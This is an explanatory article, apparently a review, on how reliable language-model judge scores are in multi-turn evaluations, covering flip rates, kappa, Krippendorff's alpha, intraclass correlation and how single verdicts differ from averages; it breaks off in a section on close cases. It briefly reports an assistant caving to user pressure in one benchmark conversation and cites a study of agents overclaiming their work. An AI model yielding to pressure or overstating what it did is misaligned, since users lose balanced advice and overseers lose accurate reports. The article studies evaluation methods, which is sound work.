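# Statistical reliability of language-model judge scores in multi-turn evaluation

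## How language models judge conversations

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do many customer-service agents and tutoring programs. Comparing two of these systems requires a way to grade their conversations. A short script can grade a multiple-choice test, but it can't grade a conversation about a job offer or a draft letter, because there is no single correct outcome to check. Human graders are slow and expensive. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) report in *SimulatorArena* that they spent about 10,000 US dollars to collect and rate 909 conversations between people and assistants.

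Many evaluations use a second language model to do the grading, a method called LLM-as-a-judge. The model that grades is the judge, and the model being evaluated is the target model. The same judge may give a different score if it grades the same conversation again.

### One evaluation from start to finish

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark, or standard set of tests, for how assistants affect their users. In one example, a learner who cannot decide between a design course and a programming course asks the assistant to choose. The test checks whether the assistant still invites the learner to weigh the options.

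Each test conversation starts from a scenario that describes the user's circumstances, the user's goal and some planned moves for particular turns. For example, the user might stress at turn three that the enrolment deadline is close. The scenario does not fix the wording of any message.

A simulated user, another language model (here Claude Sonnet 5), then plays the learner. Before each message, it writes a short private plan that covers the assistant's last reply and the next planned move. The target model receives only the messages and any standing instructions from the scenario. A turn is one message and the target model's reply, and an ImpactBench conversation has at most six turns. The transcript is the full text of the finished conversation.

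The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, then receives a prompt containing the transcript and a rubric, which is a written description of what to look for. In the course example, the rubric requires the assistant to invite the learner to analyse the options, so a comparison written by the assistant alone would not be enough. Some rubrics include a rule for conflicting evidence, since an assistant may do one thing early in a conversation and the opposite later. The prompt omits the simulated user's instructions and whether the behaviour counts as good or bad. The judge returns a verdict of present or absent, with a justification of one to three sentences. Ordinary software then converts the verdict into a pass or a fail.

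The last step is to average the results, because a single pass is weak evidence about a model. ImpactBench covers 809 behaviours with three basic scenarios each, and every scenario has a teenage and an adult version. Each version produced only one conversation with each target model, for a total of 4,854 conversations per model. The reported score is the percentage of conversations that passed, split by the kind of behaviour. GPT-5.6 Terra passed 75.1% of the tests for desirable behaviour and 68.4% of the tests for avoiding harmful behaviour.

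### MT-Bench and the two formats of judging

The method emerged in 2023 with a much simpler design. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding. In one, the first message requests a travel blog post about Hawaii, and the second requests a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. The benchmark has no simulated user, so the second message is the same whatever the target model wrote first. This causes little trouble because a follow-up such as a request to explain the answer again to a five-year-old fits almost any first answer.

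MT-Bench used GPT-4 as its main judge, in two formats. In the first, now usually called pointwise scoring, the judge receives one model's conversation, writes a short explanation and gives a score from 1 to 10. Each turn gets one score, and a model's final score is the average of all 160. GPT-4 scored 8.99, and Vicuna-13B, a small open model of the time, scored 6.39.

In the second format, pairwise comparison, the judge receives two conversations that began from the same question and decides which assistant did better, or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues first tried splitting the two turns into separate prompts, and found that GPT-4 then had trouble locating the earlier answer it needed. Putting both complete conversations into one prompt, with an instruction to focus on the second question, greatly reduced the problem. A model's result in this format is its win rate, the share of comparisons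 it wins. In non-tied cases, GPT-4's pairwise verdicts matched those of human experts 85% of the time, while the experts matched one another 81% of the time.

Evaluating ten target models takes ten pointwise scores per question, but 45 pairwise comparisons. The number of comparisons doubles if the judge sees each pair in both orders, a common precaution because the order can affect the verdict. However, Zheng and colleagues warned that pointwise scores may miss small differences and may shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes.

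In *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple Judges*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had five judge models compare pairs of dialogues overall and on ten separate qualities, with "Fair" as the verdict for a draw. Pairwise comparison can also test a model against itself. In *TurnWise* (2026), GPT-4.1 compares a model's reply in a multi-turn conversation with the same model's reply to an equivalent single message. A win rate below 50% means the model does worse in conversation than its general ability would predict.

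*ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that call software tools, uses pointwise scoring, with one judge call for each of five aspects of a dialogue. Each aspect gets a score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the dialogue's total is a weighted sum of these scores. Correctness has a weight of 0.30, so a one-level drop in correctness lowers the total by 0.075. Because the scale is coarse, a one-level change in 4% of the dialogues would produce a gap of 0.01 between two models' averages on one aspect, and *ToolTurns* does not treat gaps of that size as meaningful.

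### Where the user's messages come from

MT-Bench no longer separates the strongest models. Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) noted in *MultiChallenge* that the leading models already had near-perfect scores on it. Later evaluations mostly use longer conversations, where a fixed follow-up message becomes a problem.

A user's reply of "yes" or "that one" makes sense only if the assistant has just asked the expected question. Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, give this as their reason for not replaying recorded customer messages to a new agent. Gosai, Vuong and colleagues (2025), in *Audio MultiChallenge*, describe the same problem in spoken dialogue. Even a slight change in the first reply can make the later recorded messages and their rubrics meaningless.

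One remedy is to fix the entire conversation history, including the assistant's replies. *MultiChallenge* supplies conversations of up to ten turns, five on average, and the target model writes only the last reply. *Audio MultiChallenge* does the same with conversations of three to eight turns. Every target model then responds to the same context, so their replies can be compared directly. But other models wrote the earlier replies, so the test measures how well a model continues a conversation without showing how it would have conducted the whole conversation itself.

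A simulated user removes that limit because its messages respond to whatever the target model wrote, but it also adds another language model, with its own habits, to the measurement. Dou and colleagues found that GPT-4o, when prompted to play a user, wrote wordier and more polite messages than real people do. They then added a detailed profile of a user's knowledge and writing style to the prompt, and compared the ratings assistants earned with simulated users to the ratings people had given. With the profiles, the rank correlation between the two sets of ratings rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for mathematics tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for document writing. A rank correlation is 1 when both sets of ratings put everything in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The human conversations in the study averaged about seven turns.

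### How much of the conversation the judge scores

Evaluations also differ in what the score is about. It may concern the last reply, each turn in its context or the whole transcript.

*MultiChallenge* gives judges the narrowest task. For every conversation, a human wrote one yes-or-no question that a judge can answer from the final reply alone. In one conversation, the user mentions early on that his girlfriend has a nut allergy and later asks for dessert recipes, and the judge only has to say whether any recipe contains nuts. These judges agreed with experienced human raters 93% of the time. When Sirdeshmukh and colleagues instead gave judges the raw conversation and asked for an evaluation, agreement fell to 36%. The comparison shows that a good rubric can greatly improve agreement, but it changes both the amount of text and the precision of the question, so it does not show that long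 transcripts alone make judges unreliable.

Scoring each turn in context gives a running record of the assistant's performance. *Enjoy Your Talk* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to score every turn in EYT-Bench, a benchmark of personal conversations that last up to ten turns. The judge scores each turn for empathy, fit with the user's persona and natural manner. The score for each quality is the sum of five sub-scores of 0, 0.5 or 1, so it ranges from 0 to 5. At the end of the conversation, the same judge receives the full transcript and judges whether the assistant helped the user reach the scenario's goal.

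That second ruling can catch failures that the turn scores miss. Luo and Gao point out that the most damaging failures of business agents involve more than one turn, as when an agent asks again for information the customer has already given or contradicts an earlier commitment. Each reply may look fine by itself. Scoring only the final reply can also miss failures. In one ImpactBench conversation, the simulated user was weighing a job offer in another city. GPT-5.6 Terra began with a framework for comparing the options, gave in to pressure and told the user to "Turn down this offer", then went back to discussing trade-offs, so its final reply showed no sign of the lapse. A judge that scores the whole transcript must combine all of this into one verdict, and reasonable readings of the transcript can differ.

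### Why a score is a random draw

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each position it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks one by a weighted random choice, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes. A setting called temperature controls how far the choice can stray from the likeliest token. If the model gives token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

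$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a judge has written its explanation and is about to write the score. At temperature 1, the token "7" has a probability of 60% and "8" has 40%, so on average two calls in five would return an 8 for the same conversation. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become 69% and 31%. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of "7" approaches 100%.

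In practice, randomness enters before the judge gives a score. Most judge prompts call for an explanation first, and a different word near the start of that explanation can lead to a different argument and a different score. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation and grammar benchmark, notes that repeated runs differ most for reasoning models, whose long chains of thought give an early difference more room to grow.

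Setting the temperature to 0 removes the deliberate randomness, though some variation usually remains. *GYROval* (2026) recounts an experiment by the company Thinking Machines Lab, which ran a large open model 1,000 times on one prompt at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. The texts became identical only when the lab switched to software whose arithmetic does not depend on how many requests the server is processing together. Commercial services do not guarantee identical texts, and according to Anthropic's documentation, results at temperature 0 are not fully deterministic. When GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini served as judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), they changed their verdicts less often at temperature 0 but still changed some.

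A repeatable score is not necessarily a better one. The judge in the example above would average 7.4 over many calls at temperature 1, but at temperature 0 it returns 7 every time, which hides that it was nearly split. *GYROval* cites the researcher Miller's warning that a lower temperature may reduce the visible variation only by biasing the result.

### Mean, variance, standard deviation and standard error

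Suppose a judge scores one transcript five times and returns 7, 8, 7, 6 and 8. The mean score is 36/5 = 7.2.

The variance measures how widely the scores spread around the mean. The five differences from 7.2 are −0.2, 0.8, −0.2, −1.2 and 0.8, and their squares add up to 2.8. Dividing by four, one less than the number of scores, gives a variance of 0.7. Dividing by five would slightly understate the spread, because the mean comes from the same five scores. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 0.84, and is in the same units as the scores. A single call to this judge therefore typically gives a score a little under one point from the mean.

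*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports a test in which a judge scored 30 single answers five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0, but the rank correlation between the answers' mean scores and their intended order stayed near 0.88.

The standard error estimates how much the mean would vary from one set of five scores to another. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of scores, which here is 0.84/√5, or about 0.37. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many scores, or 20 in this case.

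The same formula applies to an average over scenarios if the scenarios are independent. If a target model's scores on 80 scenarios had a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of its average score would be 2/√80, or about 0.22 points.

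## What reliability means and how it is measured

A standard error describes how uncertain one average is. Research on judges more often reports a reliability coefficient, which usually lies between 0 and 1. Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated under stated conditions. Validity is the degree to which it measures what it is meant to measure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable even though its readings are wrong.

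The stated conditions matter, because papers on judges use "reliability" for at least four properties.

| Property | What to compare | Common measures |
|---|---|---|
| A judge agrees with itself | Repeated runs of one judge on the same transcripts | Flip rate, intraclass correlation |
| Judges agree with each other | Different judge models on the same transcripts | Cohen's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha |
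| A judge agrees with people | Judge verdicts and human verdicts on the same transcripts | Accuracy, correlation, Krippendorff's alpha |
| An evaluation ranks target models consistently | Rankings from repeated evaluations, with the same judge or another | Kendall's tau |

A judge's individual verdicts can change from run to run without changing which models rank highest. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge ten target models on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 single-message prompts. The judge compared each answer with one from a fixed reference model, and the whole evaluation was repeated ten times at temperature 0. On average, 4.9% of the verdicts differed between any two runs. These changes largely cancelled out in the models' win rates, so the best model, the top three and the top five were the same in all ten runs.

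The ranking still depended on the judge. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was only 0.42 to 0.64 between Gemini's ranking and those of two Claude Sonnet judges, so Gemini put 18 to 29% of the model pairs in the opposite order from the Sonnet judges. Ayyagari warns that these figures are sensitive to a length limit that cut off some of the longer answers.

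### Flip rate

The simplest measure of a judge's agreement with itself is the flip rate, the share of judge samples that fall outside the majority verdict. If a judge compares the same two conversations $N$ times and returns A, B or a tie $n_A$, $n_B$ and $n_{\text{tie}}$ times, then

$$\text{FR} = 1 - \frac{\max(n_A, n_B, n_{\text{tie}})}{N}$$

*The Coin Flip Judge?* reports a mean flip rate of 13.6% for its two judges on 29 pairs of single answers, and concludes that roughly one in seven verdicts would change on a re-run. That conclusion does not follow. The flip rate is the chance that one run departs from the majority verdict. Two runs differ when either one returns the majority verdict and the other does not. For an item with two possible verdicts and a minority share of $p$,

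$$P(\text{two runs differ}) = 2p(1-p)$$

If 14% of the runs on an item give the minority verdict, the chance that a re-run changes the verdict is 2 × 0.14 × 0.86, or about 24%.

The average chance of disagreement between two runs over a whole benchmark also depends on how the instability is distributed among the items. An item with a 5% flip rate has a 9.5% chance of getting different verdicts in two runs, while an evenly split item has a 50% flip rate and a 50% chance of disagreement. If every item has two possible verdicts and the mean flip rate is 14%, the average chance of disagreement can be anywhere from 14% to 24%. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, 14 of the 29 questions had a mean flip rate of 2.9% and the other 15 had a mean of 23.6%, so the average chance of disagreement was at most about 21%, ignoring ties.

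Flip rates from different papers are comparable only if the definitions match. Ayyagari defines the flip rate as the share of all pairs of runs whose verdicts differ, which is a different quantity from the flip rate in *The Coin Flip Judge?*. If ten runs split nine to one, the flip rate would be 10% in *The Coin Flip Judge?* but 20% by Ayyagari's definition, because the odd run differs from the other nine in 9 of the 45 possible pairs.

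Ayyagari also separates how many items are unstable from how unstable they are. In a pilot with 50 Arena-Hard prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict changed at least once on 20% of the prompts, and on those prompts 32.2% of pairs of runs differed. Multiplying these gives the overall rate of disagreement between runs, 6.4%. The share of items with at least one change tends to grow with the number of runs, so a judge tested 50 times will look unstable on more items than the same judge tested ten times.

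### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who choose labels at random will sometimes agree, and they will agree often if both use one label much more than the other. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives an example in which both raters use one of two labels 95% of the time. They would agree by chance on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of the items, so an observed agreement of 90%, though high, would be slightly worse than chance.

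Cohen's kappa corrects for this when there are two raters. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and in the example above it is about −0.05. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the majority verdicts of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini matched on 22 of the 29 questions, or 76%. Kappa was 0.51, which implies that the two models would have agreed on about half of the questions by chance.

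Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters, to ordered scales and to data with missing ratings. It compares the disagreement within items to the disagreement expected if the same ratings were shuffled among the items:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}, \qquad D_e = \sum_{v}\sum_{v'} p_v\, p_{v'}\, \delta(v, v')$$

Here $D_o$ is the average distance between two ratings of the same item, $p_v$ is the share of all ratings that have the value $v$, and $\delta$ is the distance between two values. For unordered labels, the distance is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. For numerical scores, it is usually the squared difference. For ordered categories, it grows with the gap in rank, so the ratings "A" and "B" are farther apart than "A" and "tie".

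Suppose a judge scores four conversations twice, giving 7 and 7, 8 and 7, 5 and 5, and 9 and 8. The squared differences are 0, 1, 0 and 1, so their average, $D_o$, is 0.5. Two scores picked at random from all eight have an average squared difference of 3.5, so alpha is 1 − 0.5/3.5, or about 0.86.

Haldar and Hockenmaier calculated both accuracy and alpha for 761 comparisons of two-turn MT-Bench conversations, each with votes from at least two people. The human votes had an accuracy of 0.827 but an alpha of only 0.478. Haldar and Hockenmaier attribute the gap to chance agreement. That is probably only part of the explanation, because accuracy compares a vote with the majority of the human votes, whereas alpha compares individual votes with each other. If 17.3% of the votes on every item were in the minority and there were no ties, two randomly chosen people would agree only 71% of the time,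 by the flip-rate arithmetic. Alpha also penalised opposite verdicts more than disagreements that involved a tie.

| Compared with human votes | Accuracy | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Other people | 0.827 | 0.478 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.719 | 0.426 |
| GPT-4 | 0.671 | 0.396 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.668 | 0.385 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.556 | 0.239 |

The two measures rank the judges in the same order, so the choice between them mainly affects how good the agreement appears. A common convention treats an alpha of 0.8 as the threshold for good agreement. The human raters fell far short of that, so their own alpha is a more useful benchmark for this task. Qwen3-32B came fairly close to it.

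### Intraclass correlation and McDonald's omega

For numerical scores, reliability is often defined as a share of variance. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the part of the total variance that comes from real differences between the conversations. In the common version known as ICC(2,1), it is

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_C^2}{\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_R^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

where $\sigma_C^2$ is the variance between conversations, $\sigma_R^2$ is the variance between the raters' average scores, and $\sigma_E^2$ is the remaining variance. The raters can be different judges or repeated runs of one judge. If one judge always gives a point less than another, $\sigma_R^2$ grows and the ICC falls, even though the two judges rank the conversations identically. Leaving $\sigma_R^2$ out of the denominator gives a coefficient for relative standing alone.

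*The Coin Flip Judge?* treated 50 repeated scores of each answer as if they came from 50 different raters. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.575 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.774 for GPT-4.1-mini, so noise made up about 42% and 23% of the variance in their scores, respectively.

McDonald's omega applies to a total made up of several scores, such as the scores for separate rubric criteria. It allows some of them to be more informative than others. The underlying model assumes that each conversation has one hidden quality $\theta$, with a variance of 1, and that score $j$ equals a constant plus $\lambda_j\theta$ plus noise with variance $\psi_j$. The loading $\lambda_j$ measures how strongly the score follows the hidden quality. Omega is the share of the total's variance that comes from that quality:

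$$\omega = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2 + \sum_j \psi_j}$$

For three criteria with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and noise variances of 0.19, 0.36 and 0.84, omega is 4.41/5.80, or 0.76. Cronbach's alpha, an older coefficient unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha, assumes equal loadings and gives 0.72 for the same data.

Researchers can also compute omega over repeated runs. Ayyagari cites a study in which Schroeder and Wood-Doughty did this and found that omega fell as the temperature rose. This omega describes the combined score from all the runs, so it doesn't measure the reliability of a single call. For example, if one score has a reliability of 0.575, the mean of five such scores has a reliability of about 0.87.

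### Why similar conversations make a judge look unreliable

All of these variance-based coefficients depend on how much the conversations differ in quality. If the conversations are all about equally good, there is little real variance, so the same amount of noise makes up a larger share of the total. Psychologists call this range restriction.

Reliability depends on how much the answers differ in quality as well as on the judges' noise. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan deliberately paired answers of similar quality, and they averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Across both judges, noise had a variance of 0.359 and made up 44.7% of the total variance, which leaves about 0.444 for real differences and gives a reliability of 0.55. If the noise stayed the same but the real differences had a standard deviation of 2 points, their variance would be 4 and the reliability would rise to 4/4.359, or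 0.92, with no change in the judges. In practice the noise might change too, since a score near 10 has little room to move upwards.

The standard error of measurement avoids this problem because it expresses the noise in points. It equals the standard deviation of the observed scores times $\sqrt{1-r}$, where $r$ is the reliability. In the example it is 0.60 points for both sets of answers. It is more useful than the coefficient for judging how far to trust a particular score.

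*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) tested how far the choice of material can determine a reliability coefficient. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions, each with a checklist of ten facts. Zhu chose which facts went into each answer, so the correct verdicts were known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each fact was present and returned usable output for 180 answers. It got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong, almost always by accepting a missing fact.

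Zhu computed the Kuder-Richardson coefficient, or KR-20, which is Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no items:

$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

Here $K$ is the number of checklist items, $p_j$ is the share of answers that received a yes on item $j$, and $s^2$ is the variance of the total scores. KR-20 was 0.5223 on the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 on the error-free ones, so a perfect judge would have received nearly the same mediocre coefficient.

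KR-20 is high when answers that contain one fact also tend to contain the others, but each of Zhu's answers had a random selection of facts. About 55% of the facts were present, so the ten values of $p_j(1-p_j)$ add up to about 2.47. The error-free totals had a variance of about 4.67. KR-20 is therefore 10/9 × (1 − 2.47/4.67), or about 0.52, even with no judge errors.

The near-perfect match was partly a coincidence. When Zhu added random errors to the correct verdicts at the judge's error rates, KR-20 fell to 0.470 on average. Claude Haiku's real errors clustered within particular answers, which made those answers look more consistently good and raised the coefficient back to 0.522. Errors can therefore increase a coefficient like KR-20 if the judge makes them consistently.

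Zhu then simulated other sets of answers while keeping the error rate at 4.72%. KR-20 ranged from 0.01 when the answers had no underlying differences in quality to 0.68 when the differences were widest. Judges with error rates of 10% and 20% received almost the same coefficient, 0.451 and 0.457, when the less accurate judge had a more varied set of answers. The real data come from one judge and artificial single answers, but the formula would work the same way for a checklist applied to long transcripts. Zhu recommends reporting the spread of the material alongside any coefficient and, where correct verdicts exist, the coefficient that a perfect judge would get.

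These results weaken a stricter reading of reliability. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested seven judge models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each judge rated the same material with an original prompt and with three slightly altered versions that contained typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. A statistical model then estimated the hidden quality of each item from that judge's ratings. The resulting coefficient, called marginal reliability, is

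$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) + \overline{\sigma^2}}$$

where $\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)$ is the variance of the estimated qualities and $\overline{\sigma^2}$ is the average uncertainty of those estimates. Choi and colleagues require a value above 0.7, and take a low value as a sign that a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". Zhu objects that the spread of quality in the material helps to set the value.

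Choi and colleagues' own results fit Zhu's objection. On TopicalChat, a collection of dialogues, all seven judges had coefficients between 0.34 and 0.53 for understandability, rated on a two-point scale, and between 0.57 and 0.87 for naturalness, rated on a three-point scale. When Choi and colleagues switched naturalness to a five-point scale, GPT-4o's coefficient rose from 0.57 to 0.95. The model had not changed, so its original coefficient can't have reflected a fundamental lack of capability. Their practical advice is more moderate than their threshold, since they suggest adjusting the rating scale when the coefficient is low.

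Comparing judges on the same material and scale is fairer. For example, GPT-4o reached a coefficient of 0.84 and GPT-4o-mini 0.67 for the helpfulness of single responses. Even then, the judge with the higher coefficient is not necessarily more accurate, because consistent errors can raise the coefficient.

### Consistent judges can be wrong

Repeating a measurement reveals random error but not a mistake that the judge makes every time. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, measured both kinds of error in two small models run on a local computer, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models scored 300 single answers on a scale from 0 to 100, three times each, and nine people scored the same answers. The answers came from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which is very weak by current standards.

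| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average difference from the human score | +23.0 points | +9.5 points |

LLaMA-3-8B was the more consistent but less accurate of the two judges. Its correlation with human scores was 0.592 for factual questions and 0.026 for mathematics. Range restriction is unlikely to explain the low overall correlations, because the human raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with each other, so the answers differed enough for people to tell them apart. Both judges are old and small, and a stronger judge might agree with people much better. However, both judges gave nearly identical scores across runs, so their consistency did not reveal their low agreement with people.

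Current judges can be very consistent. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 classified 774 records of AI agents' work eight times each, and all eight verdicts matched for 91.1% of them. This shows that another run would rarely change a verdict, but not whether the verdicts are accurate.

Agreement between different judges does not prove accuracy either. Tiwari's two judges correlated more strongly with each other (0.531) than either did with the human scores. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took 84 errors that one judge had made with high confidence and checked the verdicts of three language-model judges on the same items. The three judges repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected if their mistakes had been independent.

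## How much scores change when the same conversation is judged again

The most direct way to test a judge's agreement with itself is to send it the same prompt several times and count the changes. In some published experiments a large share of the verdicts changed between runs, while in others the scores hardly moved. Much of this difference arises because some results describe single verdicts and others describe averages over many conversations, although the judge, its settings and the material being judged matter too.

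### Experiments with unstable verdicts

In *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) made an early objection to setting the temperature to 0 and treating the repeatable output as reliable. They argued that this output is still one draw from the model's probabilities, and that returning the same draw every time only produces "fixed randomness". They had three small open judges (Starling-LM-7B-beta, Gemma-1.1-7b-it and Llama-3-8B) each pick the best of five answers to 55 questions, 100 times per question at each of five temperatures. On the two-turn MT-Bench questions, McDonald's omega ranged from 0.42 to 0.73 at temperatures above 0.

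The study's argument is more convincing than its numbers. The MT-Bench part used only eight questions, one from each category. Omega measures the reliability of all 100 runs together. If the runs are equally informative, an omega of 0.6 implies a reliability of only 0.6/(100 − 99 × 0.6), or about 0.015, for a single verdict, which would be almost pure noise. The verdicts were letters from A to E and had to be converted to numbers to calculate omega, which may have distorted the values. Omega also did not always fall as the temperature rose, contrary to what Ayyagari's summary of the study suggests. It fell for Gemma on two of the three benchmarks, but rose for Llama-3-8B on one of those two.

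Haldar and Hockenmaier used far more conversations. They had three judges compare each of 761 pairs of two-turn MT-Bench conversations three times, at a temperature of 0.6 and with ties allowed. Krippendorff's alpha across each judge's three runs was 0.265 for Llama-3.1-70B, 0.507 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.563 for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B was the most consistent, but it gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the comparisons. On the other 38.7%, at least two of the three pairs of runs disagreed, so two of its runs disagreed on at least about 26% of the comparisons on average. All three judges are open models from 2024 and 2025.

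*The Coin Flip Judge?* uses fewer items but repeats each judgment many more times. Yagubyan took 29 single-turn tasks in ten categories, each with one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. Two small OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times and also scored each answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. The temperature was 1.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
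| Mean flip rate | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median flip rate | 4% | 6% |
| Highest flip rate on one question | 46% | 56% |
| Questions with no flips in 50 trials | 8 of 29 | 10 of 29 |
| Questions with a flip rate above 20% | 8 of 29 | 8 of 29 |

The mean rate is 13.6%, but few questions have a rate close to it. The highest rate is above 50%, which is possible only because the judge could declare a tie. On the question with that rate, the most common of the three verdicts appeared in 44% of the trials.

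Judge noise has a standard deviation of 0.60 points per score, so if each answer is scored once, noise alone gives the difference between the two scores a standard deviation of about 0.85 points (0.60 × √2). The average gap between the two answers was only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini.

Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, so the prompt was not the same each time. Some flips may therefore reflect the judge's preference for the first or second position.

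### Experiments with stable scores

The closest evidence on longer conversations suggests the opposite. *MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants notice unsafe intentions that emerge over three user turns. In one dialogue about a photograph of people on a cliff, the user asks harmless questions about where they are standing, then asks which part of the rock might give way. The judge, GPT-5-mini (2025), scored the assistants from 1 to 5 for safety awareness in unsafe dialogues and for helpfulness in safe ones.

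Liu and colleagues had the judge rescore the same outputs from five target models three times. They calculated 20 average scores per run, one for each combination of target model, type of dialogue and quality. The standard deviations of these averages across the runs ranged from 0.003 to 0.066 points, and half were below about 0.014. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but the averages were clearly steady. The results do not show how often the score of an individual dialogue changed.

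*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) measured how much both average scores and the scores of single outputs changed when the judge scored the same outputs again. The benchmark covers summaries, answers to questions and topic lists for German public administration, but not conversations. GPT-4o-mini, an older judge, scored 200 outputs per task ten times. The 95% intervals for the average scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. The score of a single output typically had a standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054, depending on the quality being scored.

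*ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions whose answers are lists, reports a similar pattern at a larger scale. GPT-OSS-120B judged 9,045 answers from each of three target models, scoring each answer five times at a temperature of 0.7. For Claude Opus 4.6, the average score stayed between 0.3465 and 0.3473, but 13.7% of individual answers did not get the same score all five times. No target model's average varied by more than 0.0017.

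### Why averages are steadier than single verdicts

If the run-to-run errors are independent, the standard-error formula applies here too, and the noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of conversations. The figures from *MÖVE* roughly fit this. For the quality with the least stable scores, a standard deviation of 0.054 and 200 outputs give an interval about 0.015 wide, compared with the reported 0.021. The steady averages found by Liu and colleagues are also compatible with quite noisy individual scores. If individual scores varied by 0.60 points, as in Yagubyan's experiment, an average over 1,000 dialogues would vary by only 0.019.

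Changes in individual verdicts also tend to cancel in the overall score. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), an unchanged rerun of the judge on the same Arena-Hard prompts and answers moved the overall score by about one point but changed the outcome on 21.2% of the prompts. On the full set of 500 prompts, that is 106 changed outcomes. If each change turned a win into a loss or a loss into a win, with either direction equally likely, the typical net shift would be about √106, or ten outcomes, which is two percentage points. Changes that involve a tie would move the score less. The rate of changed outcomes depends strongly on the judge, its settings and the definition of a changed outcome. Ayyagari's figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same benchmark is much lower, at 4.9%.

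Confusing variation in single verdicts with variation in averages can make a judge seem more consistent than it is. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test of judges for assistants that call software tools, Qwen3-32B's results varied by at most 0.6 percentage points across three temperatures. The paper treats this as an upper limit on the variation for a single record and argues that the variation in an average must be far smaller. But the 0.6 points is already the variation in an average over 3,771 records, and many individual verdicts could have changed in opposite directions without affecting that average.

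A steady average is enough for a leaderboard with large gaps between models, but individual scores also need to be steady when decisions depend on them. In *Same Input, Different Scores*, Lau (2026) points to companies that use judge scores to route customer queries or decide which cases need follow-up. Two identical cases could then be treated differently because they were scored on different runs.

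### Close cases change most

A judge is most likely to change its verdict when the two options are nearly equal. Suppose the judge forms a separate impression of each answer, and each impression varies independently with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the true gap is $d$, the chance that a run favours the weaker answer is

$$P(\text{reversal}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

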